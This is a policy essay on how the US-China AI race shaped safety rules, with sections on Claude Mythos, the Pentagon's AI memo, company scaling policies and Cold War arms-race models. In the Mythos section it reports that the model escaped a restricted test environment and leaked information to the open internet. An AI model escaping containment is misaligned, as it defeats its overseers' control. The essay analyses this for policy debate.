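The softening has other explanations, though. Chinese companies and legal scholars pointed out that nobody could comply with the draft as written, because no developer can guarantee that a language model's output is true. The economy was also recovering poorly from the pandemic, and the government was trying to win back technology companies after a long regulatory crackdown. The final text doesn't mention ChatGPT or the United States. Fear of falling behind probably contributed, but the drafting history doesn't show how much of the softening would have happened without it.

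Because the draft never took effect, China went from having no dedicated rules for chatbots to having some, rather than removing an existing safeguard. The rules also slowed the release of chatbots. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until August 31, after the regulator had approved it. By then ChatGPT had been available for nine months.

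Much of this safety margin is also political. Both versions required content to uphold "core socialist values," and neither required tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking. The change is therefore weak evidence of how China would treat a model that could cause a catastrophe.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. *Claude Mythos*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reports that the model had found and fixed a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used media library, and that it had escaped from a restricted test environment and leaked information to the open internet. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave a limited version to Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and a few other organizations, none of them Chinese, for defensive security work.

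Anthropic already didn't offer Claude in China, and Glasswing left out almost every company elsewhere too. But analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC thought the effects would be serious. They wrote that Chinese security companies were "completely excluded" and would improve their tools more slowly than foreign competitors. They also pointed out that Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use much of the same open-source software in which Mythos had found flaws. Glasswing members could repair their systems quickly, while Chinese companies would have to find the flaws themselves.

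The second worry is somewhat overstated, because fixes to open-source software are normally public and Chinese users can install them too. But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and anyone who learns of it late has less time to react.

Other Chinese commentators worried about business. Founder Park, an outlet for entrepreneurs, compared Anthropic's plan to collecting protection money. It also predicted that companies behind the frontier would no longer be able to train their own models on the output of the best ones, a practice called distillation. If that's right, withholding Mythos slowed Chinese developers down while also giving them a reason to hurry. But an anonymous Chinese security researcher thought it made sense to let large companies check their own systems first, and ChinaTalk found that few observers doubted what Anthropic had said about the model.

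The American government went further in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Goldstein (2026) recounts in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the department cited national security without giving details. The order applied to citizens of allied countries as well as to Chinese citizens, who already had no official access. It showed Beijing that Washington would decide who could use a frontier model. Goldstein also mentions reports that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the National Security Agency (NSA) to work on offensive cyber operations, and presumes that China and Iran were the targets.

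The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relays a Bloomberg report that Chinese officials feared the United States might turn Mythos into a cyber weapon and resented being denied it even for ordinary use. The evidence is second-hand and its sources are unnamed, but it fits the public facts and shows their fear more directly than anything in the 2023 rules. The situation fits Jervis's analysis, because a model that finds flaws to repair them can also find them to attack, and China can't see which the Americans are doing.

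Chinese companies have meanwhile tried to match Mythos. In June 2026 Jie Tang, a cofounder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, told Elon Musk that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. By August ByteDance, the creator of TikTok, was reportedly building one, and DeepSeek was promoting its work on a rival to Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code (Semafor, *China's AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US*, 2026).

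The clearest sign of progress came on November 22, when the Chinese developer MiniMax announced an internal model's code-breaking results. According to Yicai's *MiniMax披露内部模型密码分析成果* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws in modern encryption schemes and turned several theoretical attacks into ones that take seconds or minutes. It was also the first to break several designs that had been candidates in American standards competitions. ifeng's *又一国产模型官宣，AI开始走进科学发现的核心地带* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that MiniMax was using the model only internally.

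It's much less clear that Mythos made these companies go faster. They had been trying to catch up with the leading American models for years, and they also compete fiercely with one another. Semafor describes a price war that threatens their profits. Mythos gave them a specific target, but a plan to build "a Chinese Mythos" may be an existing plan under a new name. No published budget or changed timetable shows that Mythos led them to commit more than they would have anyway.

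### The encryption warning of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had promptly told the U.S. government and that the findings didn't affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

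This could put more pressure on China than Mythos did. The American government learned of the weaknesses before anyone else outside the two companies, and the statement doesn't name the affected algorithms. The companies advise moving to the American standards, but China has been choosing its own post-quantum standards since early 2025. Chinese officials therefore have to consider that the United States might be able to read traffic they had thought secure, and they don't know which systems to replace first.

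So far, though, China has shown little reaction. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the announcement on December 6 in *美人工智能企业说将加快向后量子密码迁移* (2026). It gave the companies' account without any comment from the Chinese government, and left out their remark that "American labs are not the only research labs." The American government had issued a warning on December 2, but nobody raised it at the Foreign Ministry's press conferences on December 3 and 4. We can infer very little from a few days of silence, because a government that suspected a rival of reading its messages would probably start changing its codes before it said anything in public.

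### Keeping people, companies and models at home

Beijing has been more open about treating AI as a security matter. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States, because the authorities feared that travelers might give away secrets or that the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. A similar case occurred in 2018, when Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at Washington's request. The travel advice was therefore a response to the United States, but it responded to an arrest and a trade conflict at least as much as to any advance in AI.

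The case of Manus, which makes AI agents, is harder to interpret. Its Chinese founders moved the company to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it at the end of that year. In January 2026, the Chinese Commerce Ministry began examining whether the deal complied with rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. Regulators later ordered the parties to undo the deal, and Semafor reported that some of Manus's former investors bought the company back in August.

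An American purchase triggered the order, but any government might object when a foreign rival buys one of its most promising companies. Since January 2025 the U.S. Treasury has restricted American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies, arguing that money and expertise would help a rival's military. Beijing followed that example and applied similar thinking to a sale. But the American rules didn't force Beijing to issue the order, and it could have let the deal go through without becoming less safe in the short run.

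The restrictions may soon cover models as well. Reuters reported on July 7, 2026, a few weeks after the American order on foreign access, that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. Beijing proposed export controls on AI technologies in October. The sequence suggests imitation or retaliation, but a simpler explanation is that China now has models worth keeping to itself, which was much less true in 2022.

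China's planned countermeasures have the clearest link to American policy, because Beijing has made them conditional on it. According to The Next Web, Chinese officials were drafting options before Xi's planned visit to the United States in September 2026, in case Washington acted first. The options included sanctioning American AI companies and adding them to a list of restricted entities. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had suggested sanctioning developers who steal intellectual property, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a system that reportedly rivaled the best American ones. In June, after the Pentagon blacklisted Alibaba and the carmaker BYD, China had also retaliated by imposing export controls on two American rare-earth companies. Anthropic does no business in China, so sanctioning it would do little harm and would mainly serve as a signal.

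The evidence of American influence is therefore strongest for securitization. But that influence comes mostly from restrictions, blacklists and arrests, and only the reported fear of Mythos ties it closely to an advance in AI. The American government could lower this pressure considerably without slowing its own AI companies.

### Has China cut its safety margin?

Chinese AI rules have become stricter on paper as the race has intensified, whereas they should have become looser if American pressure had led Beijing to sacrifice safety. Since September 2025, Chinese law has required providers to label AI-generated content. That same month, a national standards body published a new version of its AI safety framework, which discusses the danger that people might lose control of advanced systems. The framework is non-binding guidance, but an amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026,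 commits the state to monitoring and assessing AI risks.

China's leaders have also talked about safety more. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, Xi demanded that AI "always remains under human control," according to ChinaTalk, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Foreign Ministry's account, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, also includes an appeal for openness and an offer of 5,000 training places for developing countries. In June, a vice minister at the planning commission had spoken of stronger prevention and of exploring cooperation on AI oversight. In September, the minister of state security also called for more oversight. Because the minister heads an intelligence service, this could mean more testing, more state control, or both.

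Speeches are weak evidence of what regulators do. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's founder, suspects that Xi's speech was aimed at foreigners. He compares it to Xi's 2017 Davos speech defending open trade, after which China used economic pressure against South Korea, Japan and Australia. China's practice also gives some reason for doubt. Z.ai released GLM 5.2 after the Mythos announcement, and the powerful open model Kimi K3 followed in July 2026, both apparently without close official scrutiny. A ChinaTalk analyst observes that the government doesn't seem to check new models for dangerous cyber or biological capabilities. That is a serious gap, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. But American pressure can't have made China drop these checks if it never had them.

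Pressure could also have prevented new safeguards, which would be much harder to detect. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. In 2025 it replaced this with a vaguer promise to work on legislation for AI's "healthy development." The plan gives no reason for the change. Fear of falling behind could well explain it, but so could a preference for regulating AI piece by piece, as China had always done. This change and the softened rules of 2023 are the best evidence, though not strong evidence, that the race has made AI in China less safe.

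Mythos may even have pushed China toward restricting its own models, because it showed officials what a Chinese model might soon be able to do to the country's banks and power grids. According to Reuters, the restrictions that regulators were considering in July included keeping the most powerful future models from public release.

Four ChinaTalk writers predicted what China would do when one of its companies built such a model. Three thought a staged release like Glasswing was the most likely outcome or tied for it, with probabilities between 45% and 65%. The fourth thought the state was more likely to keep the model secret. These are informed guesses, but both outcomes would involve more control before release than Kimi K3 seems to have faced. If the state kept the model secret, other countries could not know whether anyone had tested it properly.

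## How has Chinese progress changed American policy?

American officials, unlike their Chinese counterparts, mention the rival country almost whenever they discuss AI. These mentions are weak evidence that Chinese progress caused an American decision, because a politician who already wants fewer rules can cite China to support that position. The timing of a decision is again better evidence.

### DeepSeek and the repeal of the 2023 order

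On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first prominent model of this kind, o1, four months earlier. R1 did about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming tests, and anyone could download it. A week later, American technology companies lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value in one day, and President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

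Trump had taken office on the day of R1's release and had immediately revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety, *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Under that order, any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government about its training plans, its protections against theft and the results of its safety tests. The company didn't need permission to release the model, however bad the results were, so the repeal took away an early source of warnings but no power to block a release.

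David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, soon said that R1 had proved Trump right to repeal Biden's order, which "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same," according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But R1 can't have caused the repeal. The Republican platform had promised it in July 2024, and Trump signed it a week before the model alarmed anyone in Washington. Sacks also overlooked China's 2023 rules for chatbots.

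R1 had a clearer effect on Congress. The leaders of the House committee on competition with China asked the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, to consider further chip controls aimed at DeepSeek, according to the Internet Governance Project (2025). The April 2025 ban on Nvidia's H20 chip lasted only about three months, so alarm over R1 seems to have had little lasting effect on chip policy.

American companies also reacted to DeepSeek's R1 model. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that his company would "pull up some releases," an unusually plain admission that a Chinese model had changed an American timetable. R1 may have sped up later releases, but it didn't speed up OpenAI's next model, o3-mini, which came out on January 31, because Altman had already promised it for the end of the month. Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built its model (Arbel and Tokson,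 *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026).

### "Winning the Race"

In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race," with more than 90 proposed federal actions. In the plan's first sentence, the White House says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Under the plan, agencies would remove regulatory barriers, speed up permits for data centers and discourage restrictive state laws. At the launch, Trump called America "the country that started the AI race" and promised that it would win, according to CIO Dive.

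The plan was written after R1, so DeepSeek could have influenced it more than it influenced the repeal. But Trump had ordered the plan on January 23, 2025, four days before the stock market fell, and had already set its goal, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." R1 may have made the plan more urgent without changing its direction.

Biden's record is further evidence that the direction of American policy came from domestic politics. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes fear of a world dominated by Communist China as one of the few beliefs Biden and Trump shared. Biden responded by restricting chip exports and requiring safety reports at home, whereas Trump treated the rivalry as a reason to stop requiring the reports. China was closer to the American frontier by the time Trump took office, so their situations differed somewhat. Still, Biden's response shows that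 a president could believe strongly in the rivalry and also increase safety oversight.

Trump's plan also went beyond deregulation. Under it, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test frontier models for national security risks. The plan also proposed research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and screening people who order synthetic DNA, which could be used to make a biological weapon. The administration disliked the language of AI safety but was willing to support some of the same work when it was described as security.

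### The Pentagon's memo

The most explicit American statement that speed should come before caution is the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Secretary Pete Hegseth sent it to senior military leaders as a memorandum on January 9, 2026. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins," and that the department had to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment."

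Alignment usually means making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. Hegseth didn't define the word, but Arbel and Tokson read it in this sense, and no other reading fits the sentence as well. His orders applied the same reasoning to procedure:

- Suppliers had to be able to deploy their newest models within 30 days of public release, and the department would treat this as a main criterion in choosing them.
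- Officials had to remove "blockers" to rapid fielding, including obstacles in testing and certification.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement that Congress hadn't written into law.
- Officials had to weigh risks "as if we were at war."

These orders put the safety margin at risk more directly than the repeal of Biden's reporting rules did. How much of that margin the department has given up depends on what the board has waived. The legal requirements for testing still apply.

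China's part in this is hard to find. Hegseth referred to "adversaries" and "the enemy" but never named China, and he attributed the race to the pace of innovation in America's own private sector. The department's press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, promises to extend an existing American lead. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* does treat the strategy as a move in the competition with China, which is reasonable, since no other adversary has a comparable AI program. The memo has a classified annex that may discuss China at length. Judging by the public evidence, though, the general rivalry accounts for the memo's tone, but its content and date weren't a response to any particular Chinese advance.

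### The order that followed Mythos

The next major American policy was a response to an American model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. After Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, the White House drafted an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to powerful new models up to 90 days before release. Trump invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on May 21 but called it off a few hours beforehand. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

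A person familiar with the decision gave a different reason in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), saying it was mainly that Trump "just hates regulation." Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, phoned Trump to object. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that build advanced models, also spoke to the president, though Musk publicly denied pressing him to shelve the order, according to PYMNTS. The industry was divided, and Semafor reported that OpenAI supported the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, pointed out that a few calls had been enough to stop an order that gave the government no mandatory powers.

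Trump signed a revised version on June 2 without a ceremony. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models' cyber abilities are dangerous enough to make them "covered frontier models." A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory license and sets up a clearinghouse for government and industry to find and repair software flaws together.

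If Trump meant what he said in May, concern for the American lead delayed this safeguard by 12 days and contributed to cutting the review period by up to 60 days. But competition among American companies probably also mattered. PBS noted that a longer review might have seemed too burdensome for such a fast-moving industry, and a company that waits 90 days loses ground to American competitors as well as Chinese ones. Some in the industry also worried that a long review would keep them from sharing models with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

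Even so, the United States ended up with more safeguards than it had before Mythos. The rivalry probably helped in one respect, since a government that fears foreign hackers has a strong reason to find software flaws early and protect models from theft. That motive has also limited the safeguards. The order provides for tests of cyber abilities, but not for comparable tests of whether a model could help make a biological weapon or escape human control.

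Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, challenged Trump's reasoning in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026). He argued that China had imposed the world's most burdensome AI regulations for four years and had largely caught up anyway. Before releasing a chatbot, a Chinese developer must ask it thousands of politically or socially sensitive questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. Some companies waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI.

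Sheehan thought talent, money and computing power mattered much more than regulation, so he didn't credit the rules for China's success. He thought American advantages in money and computing power explained why Mythos had put the United States ahead again. His evidence is strong against the claim that a voluntary 30-day review could make the United States lose the race. It's weaker against a fear of stricter rules, because China's requirements exempt research, and a rule that delayed training could set a developer back much more.

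### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Trump again cited competition with China on September 13, 2026, when a reporter at a golf tournament in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should heed the call for a slowdown that Dario Amodei had made the day before. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins," according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. He accepted that some regulation was necessary but named none, and blamed "negative forces" for warning about things that he said wouldn't happen. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, was more open to "some guardrails," but he too said that losing the American lead would threaten national security.

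Eleven days later Xi Jinping visited the White House. That morning Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is," and that this was also China's position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi's public remarks don't support that claim about China. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that he repeated his July call to keep AI under human control. This committed Xi to nothing specific, and he may have been less enthusiastic in private. But Trump couldn't point to any public Chinese refusal that forced him to refuse too.

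When discussing DeepSeek in early 2025, Sacks cited China's closeness as a reason for fewer rules, whereas in 2026 Trump cited America's lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can take more precautions as its lead grows. A government following that logic would loosen its rules after R1 and tighten them after Mythos. If officials oppose new rules whether China is close or far behind, China's progress doesn't determine their position. They could argue without contradicting themselves that any lead is too fragile to risk, but then no American advance would be large enough to justify caution.

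### When a competitor cuts corners

Developers face their own version of this problem, which is why some of them let their safeguards depend on what competitors do.

In the April 2025 revision of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI writes that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the competitor. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

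OpenAI isn't known to have made the announcement the clause requires. Competition may still have affected its testing, because a company can shorten a test without changing any written requirement. When the revised framework came out, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026, the company replaced this commitment with goals it expects to meet whatever others do and stricter recommendations for the whole industry. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally," and promises to stay in line with them only where it can be confident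 that other relevant developers are doing the same.

Anthropic takes on its strictest requirements only if its competitors behave well, whereas OpenAI keeps its requirements unless a competitor behaves badly. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen," so it gave up a firm commitment because of a danger it expected, before any competitor had forced it to.

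Two things soften this conclusion. An Anthropic employee points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had already warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Anthropic also clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, though outsiders can no longer hold it to a promise to do so.

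Neither company's published language singles out China, and an American competitor could trigger OpenAI's clause just as easily. But a Chinese model that anyone can download would be a natural trigger, because users can remove its safeguards. Its release could then lead an American company to weaken its own safeguards without any decision by the American government.

### How companies used the China argument

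A more cynical explanation of American behavior, from the AI policy publication Transformer, is that technology companies promoted the story of a race with China to win lighter rules and government contracts. The article draws this argument from a paper that its writer was preparing with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell.

American technology companies have cited competition with China to argue for policies that favor them. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch." In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In its 2025 proposals for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI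 mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the rivalry to argue for more data centers, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules on training data.

Defense contractors made similar arguments. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House panel that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and the head of Palantir said either America or its adversaries would own AI. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's annual AI budget request grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

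This is good evidence that companies found the argument useful, but not that they won the contracts because of it, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI. The article also acknowledges that some advocates sincerely believe in the danger. It discloses that its own position isn't neutral, because Transformer's main funder also supported think tanks that helped shape Biden's China policy and has close links to Anthropic. It still counts both the think tanks and Anthropic's chief executive among the promoters of the race story.

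One could reply that Chinese competition is real, regardless of who profits from saying so. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a Stanford index in which the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in the 13 months to early 2025. By June 2026, Sheehan judged that China had largely caught up before Mythos restored some of the American advantage. MiniMax's code-breaking results also came only two weeks before the encryption warning from Anthropic and OpenAI. The results aren't directly comparable, but a country far behind probably wouldn't have produced results like MiniMax's.

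None of this refutes Transformer's main criticism that American officials imagine China racing toward AGI when its government mostly wants useful applications. Chinese companies can be close behind without their government sharing the goals Americans attribute to it. The narrow gap also doesn't show that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead. Still, the lobbying was probably more persuasive because DeepSeek had made the threat visible. That makes it hard to tell how much of the change in American policy was caused by Chinese progress, since the same decision may need both a Chinese advance and an American company eager to use it.

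### Does cutting rules buy security?

Abiri argues that even if Chinese progress did persuade Washington to loosen its rules, doing so would be a mistake on national security grounds. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight brings. That belief assumes that a burst of speed creates a lasting lead, that oversight slows innovation substantially, and that racing without safeguards makes a country safer.

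Abiri rejects all three. He takes the narrowing gap as a sign that a lead disappears within months, while the loss of safeguards may last much longer. On the second assumption, he relies heavily on environmental regulation, which a review of the research found generally has small effects on competitiveness. Finally, he expects weaker oversight to make cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more likely, which would endanger the country that deregulated along with everyone else. He calls it "mutually assured deregulation" when each country drops its rules for fear of the other and both become more vulnerable.

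Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, reject the race metaphor because competition in AI has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing. They also argue that the leader's efforts to advance can help its rival advance too. OpenAI kept its methods for o1 secret, but releasing the model showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Chinese companies can also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

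If they are right, an American advance gives China new knowledge as well as a reason to hurry, and China could catch up without cutting its safety margin. In the worked example above, this would partly reverse the effect of A's push on the capability gap.

But short leads can be more valuable than either argument allows. A country that knows about a flaw in a rival's encryption may be able to read years of confidential messages before the rival discovers the flaw. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some advantages have lasted for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that make advanced chips, although they think AI knowledge spreads more easily. They also expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to keep self-improving AI from making a small lead permanent, but a cautious government might not want to rely on that forecast.

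They write that a race puts real pressure on developers but can also provide "a convenient alibi to labs that deprioritize safety." Outsiders cannot tell whether a lab is responding to that pressure or using it as an excuse.

### Where the China argument lost

The argument has also failed in some important cases. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation ran advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand." The House passed the ban in May, four months after R1, but in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

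In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of the most powerful models. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz carried a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how they were used. A year later, after DeepSeek had become widely known, he signed a different law that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

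The new law is milder than the one he vetoed, and fear of China may be part of the reason. But California adopted its first safety law for frontier AI after Chinese models, which had once seemed far behind, had nearly caught up.

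## Would each country have raced anyway?

A foreign advance often comes just before a policy that already had supporters, as DeepSeek's R1 came before the American AI Action Plan. A counterfactual test compares the policy with what the same government would have done without the advance, and only the difference counts as induced.

A foreign program caused none of a government's spending if the government would have approved the same budget anyway, even though a minister may sincerely believe that the program forced him to spend more. Sometimes a foreign program changes only the timing. When Sam Altman wrote after DeepSeek released R1 that OpenAI would "pull up some releases," he was probably talking about models OpenAI would have released later anyway.

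### Richardson's equation

Between the world wars Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, tried to describe arms races mathematically. Let x be the first country's effort and y the rival's. The rival's effort then changes at the rate

dy/dt = l·x − b·y + h

The term l·x is the rival's reaction to the first country, and b·y is the restraining effect of cost, which grows as the effort takes up more of the budget. The last term, h, is the rival's own drive, which would keep the effort going even if x were zero. Richardson thought of h mainly as grievance, but in AI it also covers profit, prestige and economic growth.

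The rival's effort settles at y = (l·x + h)/b, where x is the first country's effort. Suppose that x = 4, l = 0.5, b = 1 and h = 2. The rival's effort then settles at 4. Without the first country it would settle at 2, so the first country induces half of it. If the first country cuts its effort from 4 to 2, the rival's settles at 3. The rival's effort falls by only a quarter when the first country halves its own, so an observer who expected the rival to match the cut might wrongly conclude that it wasn't reacting at all.

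Richardson wrote a matching equation for the first country, which reacts too. If both countries have the constants above, each settles at 4. If the first country's own drive then falls from 2 to 1, the rival's effort drops to about 3.3 and the first country's to about 2.7. The first country's effort falls by more than its drive did because it now faces a weaker rival. Part of what looks like its own push was therefore a response to the rival, and asking who started the race may not be very useful. If the two reactions are strong enough compared with the restraining effect of cost, the efforts never settle, as in Jervis's case where canceling a dollar of attack takes more than a dollar of defense.

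The equation leaves a lot out. It assumes that more effort by one country always leads its rival to make more effort too, although in some of the race models described earlier, laggards give up. It also treats a country's own drive as fixed, although its ambitions may have grown out of an earlier foreign push. The equation doesn't represent export bans well, since a ban raises the rival's costs as well as its motive to race. And y measures effort, which isn't the same as risk.

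### Why the numbers rarely settle it

It is hard to estimate l because the same AI discoveries reach both countries at about the same time, so we rarely see the first country's effort change while everything else stays the same. If two countries ignore each other completely, so that l = 0 for both, and a new training method raises each one's own drive from 2 to 4, both double their effort, and a chart of their spending looks like an arms race. If one of them has more capital and moves a few months sooner, the other will seem to be following it.

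Something like this happened after ChatGPT came out. Companies in the United States, China, Europe and the Gulf invested in language models because ChatGPT had shown that a mass market existed. Chinese developers would have invested less, or later, without it, so the counterfactual test counts some of their investment as induced. But they were copying a success, not acting out of fear, so a high induced share doesn't by itself show that a country felt threatened.

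The best evidence comes when one country changes course for reasons unrelated to the other, such as an election, a budget crisis or a scandal. If the other country then changes course too, it is probably responding. There have been few such cases in AI in the four years since ChatGPT, and neither government publishes everything it spends. Governments also act on what they expect a rival to do, so one may respond before the other has changed course. The Cold War lasted much longer, and historians can now read many of its records.

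### Action and reaction in the Cold War

In a speech on September 18, 1967, Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, made the best-known statement that arms races sustain themselves. He said that whatever either side intended, its actions, or even actions it might realistically take, "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side." *Action, Reaction* (2014), an essay by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon on Arms Control Wonk, reproduces the passage.

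McNamara's example was missile defense. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he argued that if the United States built a heavy defense against Soviet missiles, the Soviets would build enough additional missiles to cancel it out. His own planning rule helps explain why reactions could be so strong. In the abridged text of his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), he said that security required assuming a "worst plausible case" about an enemy's abilities and intentions. When both sides plan this way, each buys more than the other's actual forces would require.

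McNamara's conduct fits the theory less well. He used the same speech to announce a limited missile defense, officially against China, although his argument weighed against building one. Five years earlier he had privately advised President Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for nuclear forces and "double it and buy it." He wanted to deter the Soviet Union, but also to make Americans confident that their country could do so. The resulting arsenal was partly a reaction to Soviet missiles and partly a product of American caution, which would have remained however much the Soviet Union cut back.

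In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the idea of a spiral, mainly on factual grounds, and called it a "portentous tautology." People who believed in the spiral held that the Pentagon habitually exaggerated Soviet plans and then overspent to meet them. Wohlstetter found that from the early 1960s American forecasts had usually been too low. In the earlier "missile gap," analysts had expected too many Soviet intercontinental missiles but too few of the shorter-range ones aimed at Europe. He also thought the United States was hardly racing, because by his figures its spending on strategic forces, adjusted for inflation, fell from $32.6 billion in 1952 to $7.7 billion in 1976.

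Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary and a supporter of arms control, made the same point to the House Budget Committee in 1979. He testified that Soviet spending had not responded to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

Brown's observation is good evidence that the Soviet Union had a strong drive of its own, but much weaker evidence that the Soviets weren't reacting. In Richardson's equation, a country that is still catching up goes on building after its rival cuts back. With the constants used above, suppose Soviet effort stands at 1, far below the 4 at which it would settle, and is growing at a rate of 3. If the United States halves its effort, Soviet effort still grows, at first at a rate of 2, until it settles at 3. An American official watching this would see what Brown saw, even though American effort had induced half of the 4 the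 Soviets had been heading for. Brown's observation would count against any reaction only if the Soviets had already caught up, or had kept building long after the cuts.

The choice of measure also matters. American strategic budgets fell, but the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled in the 1970s because engineers had learned to put several on one missile. Soviet planners had more reason to worry about the number of warheads than about the size of the budget.

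Three analysts at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group that favors nuclear modernization, updated Wohlstetter's argument in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021). They found no evidence that other countries held back when the United States did, and they argued that restraint sometimes encouraged a buildup. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official under Reagan, told them that McNamara gave the Soviets a fixed number of targets to design against by freezing the Minuteman force at 1,000 silos. They also wrote that sending American missiles to Europe in the 1980s helped bring about a treaty that removed that whole class of weapons on both sides. If they're right, l can be negative, meaning that a push may lead a rival to do less.

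Interviews with former officials are a weak basis for such a broad finding, because many of those officials had helped run the policies they were defending. There is also at least one clear counterexample. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most American short-range nuclear weapons from service, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Gorbachev was responding to Bush, though he also had his own reasons, since the Soviet Union was falling apart and he could lose control of those weapons.

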